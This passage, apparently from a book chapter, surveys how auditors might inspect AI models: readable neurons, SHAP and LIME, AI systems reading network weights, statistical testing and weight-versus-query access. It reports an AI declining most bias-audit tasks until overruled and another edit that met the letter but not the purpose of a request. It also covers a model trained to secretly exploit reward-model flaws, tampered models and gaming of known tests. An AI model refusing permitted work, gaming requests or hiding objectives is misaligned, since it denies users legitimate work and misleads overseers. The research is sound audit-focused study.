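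In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate half-neurons, and estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones. A 2023 OpenAI project had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

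On this account, much of the mixing that looked arbitrary arises when a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

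Other groups have found supporting evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's activity about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active in two unrelated contexts, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, but it adds "John" in both. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

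*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, by contrast, found that in AlexNet, an image model, directions that combine many neurons give more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons do. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result may support Cammarata's point about early architectures more than it contradicts it. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the channel that carries information between layers, but not in the neurons.

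The strongest recent challenge concerns how many neurons a reader would have to follow. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a language model. Its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, and they concluded that few neurons matter at any one time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a greater number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons to process each token (a word or part of one), and the largest about 286,000.

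These results are compatible. Most neurons in a large model may well have a function that someone can describe, even though each word of the model's output depends on a quarter of a million neurons.

### What readable neurons would give an auditor

If the descriptions of neurons are good, an auditor can search them. In tests by Tigges and colleagues, another model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. An auditor of a lending model could look for neurons that respond to ethnicity, switch them off and see which decisions change. Finding no such neurons would be weaker evidence about discrimination, because a model can also discriminate through many neurons that each respond to something innocuous, such as a street or a first name.

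In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models when each neuron was compared with its counterpart in the original model. This comparison requires the weights of both models.

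A model can be hard to understand as a whole even when each part is readable, as with Rotterdam's 500 trees of yes-or-no tests. Describing the neurons in a large network would leave about the same problem, and the descriptions would only be approximate. Tigges and colleagues switched neurons off, then used descriptions to simulate them where they fire strongly. The simulations restored 73 per cent of the performance that could be recovered.

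An average can also hide what an auditor is looking for. A 2.9 per cent rise in loss could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from much worse ones in a few unusual cases. Descriptions also come from text that researchers have already run the model on, but one of the original reasons for this research, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), was to anticipate problems in situations that nobody had tried.

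Some leading researchers have lowered their aims. Anthropic's interpretability team long sought to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and investigating why a model misbehaved. An auditor trying to explain a specific incident may find such methods more useful than a general theory of the model.

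### Several explanations can fit the same network

Suppose a welfare model flags a recipient when exactly one of two records, A and B, shows that the person has a partner. Each record is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network has four neurons:

u₁ = max(0, A + B)

u₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)

u₃ = max(0, A − B)

u₄ = max(0, B − A)

The network computes ½(u₁ − 2u₂ + u₃ + u₄) and flags anyone whose result is above ¼. If an auditor switches off u₃ and u₄, the network still gets all four combinations of records right, apparently by counting the records marked yes and making a correction when both are. If the auditor switches off u₁ and u₂ instead, the network also gets all four right, apparently by checking whether one record exceeds the other. An auditor who tried only one of these experiments could be confident in an explanation that leaves out half of the network.

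The choice between the two explanations matters once the inputs change. If the operator later enters 0.5 for uncertain records, a person with 0.5 in both gets 0.5 from the counting neurons and 0 from the comparing neurons, so only the counting explanation predicts a flag. The whole network gives 0.5, so it flags the person even though the two records agree.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in networks they had trained on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit often had several interpretations. When the researchers started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several fitted, and one algorithm could fit in several places. They suggest that an explanation may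 not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does and how it responds to changes. That is a reasonable standard for an audit if the auditor tests the explanation on the kinds of cases it will have to cover.

An explanation of one network may also fail for another that does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how researchers changed the training settings and got networks that add modulo a prime by different mechanisms. In the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, each wave's contribution to the answer also depends on the difference between the two numbers, unlike in the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found. An operator who retrains a model every year might therefore need a new explanation each time, even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

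### Why SHAP and LIME can disagree

Most companies that explain individual decisions use much simpler tools than these. The two best known, SHAP and LIME, give each input a number for how much it contributed to a result. Both can work with query access alone, and neither is designed to describe the steps inside the model.

SHAP compares a case with one or more others. It switches the inputs from the comparison values to the actual ones, one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders. Take the loan applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, who scores 30, and compare her with someone who has an income of 20, a debt of 30 and a score of −10:

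| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | 0 | +40 |
| Debt first | +10 | +30 |
| Average (SHAP) | +5 | +35 |

The two averages add up to 40, the full difference between the scores.

LIME instead varies the applicant's income and debt and fits a simple equation to the model's scores for those variations. If the variations stay close to her actual figures, the result is the equation for her linear region, x₁ − 2x₂ + 10. An extra thousand in income therefore adds one point, and an extra thousand in debt subtracts two. By this measure debt matters twice as much as income, whereas under SHAP it was seven times as important.

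Both calculations are correct. LIME describes how small changes would affect her score, while SHAP divides the difference between her score and another applicant's among the inputs. SHAP's answer also depends on which applicant is used for comparison. If the other applicant has an income of 30 and the same debt of 10, SHAP attributes all ten points of the difference to income and none to debt. An operator who can choose the comparison can therefore make debt look decisive or irrelevant without reporting any false numbers. Averaging over many comparison cases makes the result less arbitrary, but somebody still has to choose those cases.

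An auditor should therefore ask for the comparison cases along with any SHAP values, and for the range of variations along with any LIME result. Entering a lower debt and running the model is a simpler way to find out whether less debt would have changed the decision.

### A blind test of auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested more directly how much access helps. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, if a reward model supposedly preferred recipes with chocolate, the language model would add chocolate even where it did not belong.

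The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to provoke unusual behaviour.

This is encouraging for auditors who demand disclosure, because the teams found a specific problem without first understanding the whole model. But results from only four teams are weak evidence of how often an audit would succeed. The teams also knew there was something to look for, which an auditor of an ordinary system does not.

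The exercise also does not show how much the weights helped, because every team that had them also had the training data. The researchers had trained the objective into the model partly with documents describing the reward models' supposed flaws, so a team could find strong clues by searching the data without looking inside the model.

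## Can an AI system read the parameters for the auditor?

An AI system can sometimes tell what a small network does by reading its raw weights. If it can also run calculations, it can very reliably find planted faults in somewhat larger networks. Its explanations have so far been dependable only for networks with at most tens of thousands of parameters. In the most careful experiment, it did just as well without seeing the weights.

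### Reading numbers or running code

This research began in early November, when Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, can read and write the weights of small neural networks. They trained four networks to play simplified versions of the arcade games Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, then pasted each network's 17,253 weights into a prompt and asked which game it played. Astra named all four games correctly, with a single reply to each prompt and without running code or using a calculator.

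Astra also wrote the weights of game-playing networks from scratch. In another experiment, it edited 0.016 per cent of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

The next day, Honnibal (2026) pointed out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that these experiments used two different techniques. Astra read raw numbers without tools only for networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For every language model, it wrote and ran Python code, and to improve Qwen it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Honnibal argues that a human engineer could have done the same.

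*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) identifies the Qwen edit as a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's internal activity in a fixed direction. Astra worked out the direction by comparing short texts that repeated themselves with texts that did not. The edit helped because Qwen often got stuck in loops before reaching an answer. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Takehi and colleagues themselves say the edit added no mathematical ability.

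An auditor needs to know whether an AI read the numbers itself or ran code, because the two techniques require different access. Reading the numbers requires the weights. An AI that runs code can also test the model on inputs, and query access may be enough for that. In another of the MIT experiments, Astra had to work out which of two language models had learned to flatter its users. It failed in all four attempts when it could analyse the weights with code but not run the models. After the researchers let it see some of the models' internal activity on texts it chose, it was right in all three attempts. Maier notes that this would happen by luck one time in eight.

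### Reading a game off the first layer

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days replicating the MIT work. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they report that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, both models did no better than chance. The models were therefore using the arrangement of the weights rather than guessing which games researchers tend to choose.

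Most of the useful information was in the first layer. Each input to these networks stands for one cell of a 10 × 10 board and one kind of object, such as the player or a moving obstacle, and the prompt included those labels. If an object never appears in a cell during training, the weights from that input stay close to their small starting values. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that a person can see the same thing by calculating, for each input,

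size = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²),

where the w's are its weights to the 32 units in the first layer. Three lines of Python turn the results into a heatmap. For Breakout, the map for the player shows a bar along the bottom row, which is where the paddle moves.

One reader replied that most people would not recognise the games from these maps. Goedecke answered that people would recognise them if they knew the toy games researchers use. He accepts that no human could do the sums without a computer, but calls this superhuman mental arithmetic rather than superhuman research.

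To test whether Astra could read more than a layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but said that the player caught a mole by stepping on it. In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described an object that moves down past hazards to a target on the bottom row, but it never identified the ship as the source of the hazards and called the game Frogger. The third game was a shooter whose player never leaves the middle row. In one run, Astra inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, and suggested that they fire shots. It missed this in the other two runs.

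Astra mostly recovered where things were and missed what the actions did. The equivalent in a lending model would be learning that the network uses income and debt, but not that extra income makes no difference to an applicant who earns 20 and owes 30. Auditors usually know the inputs already but not how the model combines them.

### A network that turns back into a program

In the Turing Institute study, Goworek and colleagues gave Astra and Opus 5.5 a network that plays Breakout and asked each separately to translate it into ordinary Python code. Astra had written the network, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are not zero. The two could analyse the weights with software, but their instructions did not allow them to run the network. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

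The translations also agreed on how the network works. Only six of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Neither program uses the bricks, because the network has no working connection to them. This matches the plan Astra described when it wrote the weights.

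An auditor would welcome a translation like this, but an ordinary trained network lacks the features that made it possible. Astra had begun with a plan and set only the weights the plan needed, many of them to values in the hundreds. Large weights make a unit behave like a switch. For example, a unit might output tanh(wx), a smooth function that stays between −1 and 1. If w is 500, inputs of 0 and 1 give outputs of 0 and 1, to within computer precision, so a reader can replace the unit with an if-then rule. If w is 0.08, an input of 1 gives about 0.0798, and the unit's output usually depends on the sum of many such small contributions.

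Training produces networks of the second sort. It starts from small random weights and repeatedly makes small adjustments to all of them in whatever direction improves the results. Nothing in this process pushes the network to keep each idea in one unit. Goworek and colleagues found that nearly all the weights in a trained game network were non-zero, with a typical size of 0.08 and none as large as 9. Researchers who reverse-engineer trained networks by hand also struggle with this lack of clear divisions.

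Goworek and colleagues also translated three weaker Breakout networks that AI models had written, including one that scored only 1 point. The programs matched those networks in every tested state, flaws included, so the method can work on a network that plays badly, as long as there is a program to recover.

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good program. The networks Astra wrote by hand to recognise handwritten digits were right only 50 per cent of the time on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82 per cent, and a trained network of the same design gets 97 per cent. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) set Claude Fable 5.2 a similar task, and the model fell back on hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning.

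In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) found the same trade-off with school science questions. They let three language models design a question-answering model and write all its weights. All three chose a table in which each row holds one written fact, such as that hollow bones make birds light. Deleting a row changed about one answer out of 3,530, so a reader could trace mistakes to particular rows. The best table answered 54.4 per cent of the questions correctly, while a small language model with ordinary training reached 82.1 per cent.

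An operator could in principle have an AI write a readable network instead of training one. But where that works well, the operator might as well have the AI write an ordinary program. In the Turing Institute's tests, language models wrote both networks and Python programs for the games, and the programs scored higher.

### Spotting a model that someone has tampered with

Auditors might accept less than a full explanation if an AI could warn them about a suspicious model. Goworek and colleagues tested this with language models of 190 million parameters. They gave Astra the weights of two models as text files, told it that someone had tampered with one, and asked which one. Astra could read and write files but not run code.

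Astra was right in all 10 runs when the tampering took place throughout training. When the researchers tampered with a finished model by training it a little further, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. In a harder test, Astra had to identify which of two small add-ons to a language model was malicious. It chose correctly in 23 of 32 runs, which is unlikely to be luck, although the runs reused the same four add-ons. With another set of add-ons, it was right in only 30 of 64.

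Astra never worked out what the tampering did in any of these tests. Even in the 10 perfect runs, it picked the right model from traces that were probably a side effect, and it misinterpreted them. The researchers think this test was easier because they had trained the two models separately, so the models differed in many ways. The finished model and its altered copy, by contrast, were nearly identical.

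Like the teams in the blind test of auditors, Astra was told that there was something to find, and it also had a clean model for comparison. An AI system that can only identify which of two models looks stranger is little help to an auditor who receives a single model.

### A calculator helps more than the weights

In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang tested Astra on networks closer to those that an auditor of hospitals or lenders would meet. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict who would die within a month. Because they had invented the data, they could plant a relationship and check whether Astra found it. In some networks, risk rose once a laboratory value passed 6, and in others it rose only if two laboratory values were both high.

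Astra had to explain each network and write a simpler model that reproduced its predictions. Liu and Yang counted the planted relationship as recovered if, in the simpler model, it had the right direction and was at least half as strong as in the network.

| Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Planted relationship recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 353 | Weights, no tools | 12 of 12 runs |
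| 1,217 | Weights, no tools | 5 of 6 |
| 3,457 | Weights, no tools | 4 of 6 |
| 3,457 | Calculator and weights | 6 of 6 |
| 3,457 | Calculator and predictions only | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | Calculator and weights | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | Calculator and predictions only | 6 of 6 |

Across all network sizes, Astra succeeded in 39 of 39 runs with the calculator, a tool that let it run numerical code. Query access worked as well as weight access. Without the calculator, Astra's four successes at 3,457 weights overstate its performance, because it found the combined effect of two laboratory values in only one of three runs, and in that run it estimated the effect at 2.39 times its true strength.

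Astra's replies explain the failures. It said that it could not do all the arithmetic it had planned, so it worked out how the prediction changes around one typical patient and extended that as a straight line to everybody else. This cannot capture an effect that two values have only in combination. Liu and Yang measured such an effect by comparing patients whose two values are each either 2 or 8:

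risk(8, 8) − risk(8, 2) − risk(2, 8) + risk(2, 2).

Risk here is on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. The planted relationship gives about 1.58, while any equation that only adds a separate effect for each value gives exactly zero.

In the smallest networks, Astra did more than match familiar patterns. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two 105-weight networks and reversed the signs of half the units, without changing any predictions. Astra still found the same relationships at almost the same strength.

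They also tested whether Astra could detect discrimination. They trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4 per cent of patients. Such gaps might occur if families take dying relatives home. The network's log-odds for these women were 1.60 too low, so it would estimate a true risk of 30 per cent as about 8 per cent. With the calculator, Astra identified the group almost exactly in all six runs, including three with query access only.

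A script did part of this job in less than a second. It searched combinations of up to three characteristics, with an optional age limit, and reported women farmers over 70. Two other OpenAI models with the calculator also put the boundary at 70, and a third missed the group. The script had an advantage because Liu and Yang knew what kind of group to look for when they wrote it, whereas Astra designed its own search. An auditor who suspects a particular kind of fault may therefore not need an AI, but one who does not know where to look could benefit from one.

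Liu and Yang conclude that an audit like theirs would not require a vendor to disclose its weights. That follows for smooth networks with at most 20 inputs and a fault that affects one patient in 25. It is much less certain for a fault that appears only on very rare inputs, because an AI with query access might never try them.

### How would an auditor check the AI's report?

A report is easiest to check when it contains something the auditor can run. If the AI supplies code or a simpler model, the auditor can compare it with the original on thousands of cases, as Goworek and colleagues did with the Breakout programs. Like any surrogate, the code or model can still be wrong about a small group. A written explanation without a prediction is much harder to test. Astra's success with tampered models shows that a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation.

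The AI's stated confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. When Goworek and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro shuffled game networks, which contained no usable information, it answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80 per cent. A single success is not much better evidence. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got a much smaller model to name three of the four games, taking about an hour for each. When Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 132 times, it was right only 50 times, though this was still clearly better than its 17 correct answers in 116 attempts on shuffled networks.

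An auditor should therefore mix the real model with decoys, some with planted faults to measure how many the AI finds, and some without to measure false alarms. With the calculator, Astra reported no false relationships in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. By Liu and Yang's calculation, that result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 15 per cent. At that rate, an audit office that checked 100 models, only one of which had a fault, would get about 15 false reports along with the real one.

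An auditor should count refusals separately, because one could be mistaken for a clean result. Under a one-line instruction to answer the request, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing a bias. It argued, correctly, that nobody can say a group's predicted risk is too low without a standard for what it should be. After Liu and Yang told it to choose the most defensible standard and continue, it declined none of 24. But the AI was then choosing the standard, so the auditor has to check that choice as well as the findings. The wording of the instruction also matters. When the researchers stated a standard in the prompt and used the new instruction, Astra raised false alarms about the unbiased network in all three runs.

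Astra could also satisfy a request in a way that defeated its purpose. Liu and Yang asked it to edit the biased network so that the log-odds of the affected women rose by 1.6 and nobody else's changed. A smooth network cannot do this exactly. Astra added 0.8 to every patient's log-odds, which minimised the largest error but left the gap between the women and everyone else unchanged.

Repeating the audit helps with random errors but not with shared ones. Liu and Yang trained three networks on resampled versions of the same records, and all three learned a relationship between two laboratory values that was absent from the process that generated the data. Astra described it accurately each time. An auditor might take this agreement as confirmation of a medical fact, but it shows only that the networks had learned the same chance pattern. Agreement between an AI and the software used to check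 it can also be misleading. Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote most of the code for the Turing Institute's tests of the two models, and nobody has independently reviewed that code.

### How far these networks are from models in use

Some models that make decisions about people are small enough for these methods. A network with Rotterdam's 315 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units would have 31,701 parameters, fewer than the largest network in Liu and Yang's study. But it would be harder to analyze than its parameter count suggests, because it would have far more inputs. Liu and Yang's networks had at most 20 inputs, which form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. With 315 inputs, there are 49,455 pairs and more than five million groups of three, any of which might have a combined effect. Liu and Yang also warn that their results may not carry over to tree ensembles, the type of model Rotterdam used.

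An AI system cannot read anything close to all of a language model's parameters. The two 190-million-parameter models in the tampering test contain about 380 million numbers in total. When the smaller Qwen model attempted that test, its longest runs took in about 10 million tokens. Each number takes up at least one token, so even those runs covered less than 3 per cent of the weights. Ling-2.6-1T is more than 5,000 times as large as either of the two models.

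AI systems that can run code and tests can work on larger models, but their results vary. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra try to improve language models of 0.8 billion and 9 billion parameters by editing their weights. Three attempts to improve the smaller model's mathematics used quite different edits and raised its score by 29, 5 and 27 percentage points. For the larger model, one edit gained almost 30 points on the practice problems but lost a third of a point on new ones. Astra rejected that edit, as it did in six of the 16 attempts overall. An auditor should expect similar variation when an AI investigates a large model, and should test the AI's findings on cases the AI has not seen.

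Goworek and colleagues think that AI systems can be useful here even if they are no better than human researchers, because so much of the work is repetitive. Methods such as sparse autoencoders produce millions of features from a single language model, far more than people can inspect. An AI could go through them all and give the auditor a short list to check by experiment. The auditor's only way to gauge what the AI had missed would be to plant some faults and count how many appeared on the list.

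## Can testing take the place of understanding?

Testing can show that a model rarely fails on ordinary cases, even if nobody knows how the model works. For some audits that is enough. But tests give weak evidence about small groups and almost none about rare inputs. An auditor also has to decide what the right output would have been before counting failures.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose an auditor picks n loan applicants at random, runs the lender's model on each and finds no wrong decisions. If the model's true failure rate is p, a single test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and all n do with probability

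(1 − p)ⁿ.

A high failure rate would make a clean run very unlikely. The auditor can therefore rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, every rate that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If one of the 3,000 tests had failed, the limit would be about 0.16 per cent.

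The calculation requires only query access, and it works as well for a model with a trillion parameters as for one with 13. No method of proof or reverse engineering scales nearly as well.

However, the limit applies to the average over all applicants. A group that makes up 0.1 per cent of them supplies about three of the 3,000 test cases, and three tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent in that group. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the shortcut 3/n works only when p is small.) Even if the model got every member of the group wrong, one sample in 20 would show no failures in the group because it would contain none of its members.

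An auditor who suspects a problem with the group can test 3,000 of its members, which lowers the upper limit on the group's error rate to 0.1 per cent if the tests find no errors. Random sampling would need about three million tests to include that many members. But that many records may not exist. Rotterdam's training data included only 52 people under 27. If an auditor had checked the model's output for all 52 and found no errors, the error rate for that age group could still have been as high as 5.6 per cent.

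### Why tests cannot cover every input

A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible cases, so 3,000 tests cover at most about one in 358,000 of them. A computer running 1,000 tests a second could test every case in about 12 days. With 60 such inputs, it would need about 37 million years.

This is consistent with the rule of three, which puts an upper bound on how often failures occur, however many inputs cause them. Suppose the model approves anyone for whom 20 of the 30 inputs match one pattern. If all combinations are equally common, about one applicant in a million matches it, and 3,000 random tests have about a 1 in 350 chance of including one. But someone who knows the pattern can get approved every time by matching it. To rule out such patterns, an auditor would have to try every combination or find a proof that covers all inputs.

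### When the limit does not hold

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the people the model will judge, that the model stays the same, and that the auditor knows the right answer in each case. Real audits often violate all three assumptions.

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, shows how hard it can be to get a representative sample. As Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, auditors are supposed to use records of real candidates but must leave out anyone whose race or sex was not recorded, even if the tool infers it. They may also exclude some time periods if they disclose this. If too few records remain, they can invent test cases, but the rules give no guidance on how, and different methods can lead to very different results. Invented cases are also rarely independent.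 An auditor who tests 3,000 cases made by slightly altering the records of 100 real applicants learns little more than 100 tests would show.

When a lender retrains its model, testing has to start again because the new parameters have not passed any tests. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the tests in advance can also adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

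The hardest part of testing may be finding out the right answers. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Expert reviewers can judge those decisions instead, but they miss some errors. If they miss a third of the errors at random, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/n to 4.5/n, which is still useful. If they make the same mistakes as the model, for example by undervaluing the same kind of income, their reviews won't reveal those mistakes, however many tests are run.

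### Checking consistency when nobody knows the answer

Metamorphic testing does not require the tester to know the right answers. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, often none, and compares the two outputs. An auditor may not know what score a loan applicant deserves, but can be sure that it should not depend on whether the file lists one debt of 10,000 or two debts of 5,000 to the same bank on the same terms. If the scores differ, at least one is wrong. Lighthouse Reports used the same logic when it compared male and female copies of the Rotterdam records.

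*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Jagadeesan Nair, November 2026) applies the method to neural networks that estimate how much each generator in a power grid should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost, within the grid's physical limits. Researchers normally measure the accuracy of these networks on files that describe each grid in only one way, although many other descriptions would be equally correct.

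Peng and Jagadeesan Nair defined 13 changes to the file that leave the grid's electrical behaviour the same. Some reorder the rows or swap the two ends of a power line, and others split one device into several smaller ones or add records for devices that do nothing. If d is the original file, T the change and f the network, a consistent network satisfies

P(f(T(d))) = f(d),

where P translates the new output back into the original format, for example by restoring the order of the rows. To check that the changes really were harmless, the researchers also ran a conventional solver on a sample of original and altered files.

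They tested 17 configurations, two of them published models with trained weights and the rest common designs with random weights. Every configuration failed at least six of the 13 tests, and still failed at least four when the researchers loosened the tolerance a thousandfold. For one of the published models, GridSFM-Open, just reordering rows changed the cost of the predicted power output by a median of 23.4 per cent of the solver's cost. Its predictions also violated the grid's physical limits, so this figure measures inconsistency, not money an operator would have lost.

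Anyone with query access could have found these failures, but Peng and Jagadeesan Nair needed the code and weights to trace them. They ran GridSFM-Open on an altered file, replaced some of its intermediate values with those from the original file, and checked whether the discrepancy disappeared. In one case, the discrepancy score fell from 30.5 to about 0.00005 when they replaced certain features that the program calculates before the network runs. The code for these features contained an indexing bug and three questionable design choices, one of which was to select reference points partly by their position in the file. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from code that people had written. The researchers have not yet tested a repaired version.

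The published weights also made it possible to compare each trained model with the same network given random weights. Both versions failed the same tests, so training had not made either model insensitive to the file format. In most comparisons, training had made the discrepancies larger.

A model with fixed weights can still perform differently depending on the hardware that calculates its inputs. With the same weights, a set of networks that the researchers had trained themselves had an average error of 0.0125 when a graphics processor calculated some of the inputs and 0.0885 when an ordinary processor did so.

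Passing such tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. A model that gives every applicant a score of 50 is consistent but useless. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair note that random networks can also look consistent because their outputs hardly vary. A pass means only that the tester found no violation among the changes and cases tried.

### Do auditors need to see inside?

Whether auditors should settle for testing is a long-running dispute. Casper and colleagues argue that being able to query a system is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor cannot try every input and has to guess which ones matter, so query-based methods have proved unreliable at finding hidden triggers and deliberately deceptive inputs. The auditor also cannot examine parts of the system separately, such as a filter that blocks some of a chatbot's answers. The results depend heavily on the choice of queries, explanations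 based on queries alone are often wrong, and finding a failure this way does little to show how to fix it.

Access to a neural network's weights makes the search for failures much more efficient. Software can use the weights to calculate which way to change every input at once, as verifiers do when they look for a counterexample. With only query access, the simplest way to get the same information about a model with 315 inputs is to change them one at a time, which takes 316 queries per step of the search. An auditor who has the weights can also train a language model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that its developer tried to remove come back.

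Casper and colleagues also think internal evidence can provide stronger reassurance than tests. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters its users' political views. Tests can show only that it did not do so in the conversations tried. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model's answers do not depend on the user's politics. It is not proof, however, because a classifier can miss information that is there.

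Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms using query access, replied on her blog mathbabe in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She accepts several of these limitations but denies that they matter. She argues that auditors should decide whether a system is harming people and leave the engineers who repair it to work out why. She thinks doing both creates a conflict of interest, because someone paid to fix problems has a reason to find fixable ones. She also rejects the claim that auditors have to guess at relevant inputs, since her company uses all the historical data it can get and looks at how the system treated real people. She believes that even an algorithm's programmers cannot understand it, and that its reasoning does not matter if it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

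O'Neil's argument is strong for the systems she describes. Historical records usually resemble the cases a system will handle more closely than invented cases do, and the constant monitoring she calls for deals with models that change. If a hospital's algorithm gives Black patients less care than equally sick white patients, a regulator can act on that without knowing which parameters are responsible. But a new system has no history, and past records contain few examples of rare events and none of attacks that nobody has yet tried. Casper and colleagues were mostly concerned with powerful general-purpose models, for which rare events and new attacks are among the main dangers.

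Cen and Alur take a middle position. They regard query access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because the same training data, training code and architecture can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. An auditor therefore has to test the model that people will use. They compare query access to crash-testing a car, and weight access to being able to inspect every component as well. Query access also lets an auditor use the same test on many systems. But an auditor cannot learn from it what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, which can matter in court.

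Cen and Alur suggest deciding how much more access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose the law permits a failure rate below 0.1 per cent and an auditor has run 300 clean tests. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. The operator wins if the law presumes that the model complies, because nobody has shown otherwise, but if the operator has to prove compliance, it loses until it has about 3,000 clean tests. Legislators can settle who bears the burden of proof before anyone argues about access.

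### How much is access worth?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far extra queries and computing power can make up for missing access. They used small neural networks, called probes, as simulated auditors and trained them on examples with known answers. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and how much of the audited model it could access, from final outputs alone to the activity of every hidden layer. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

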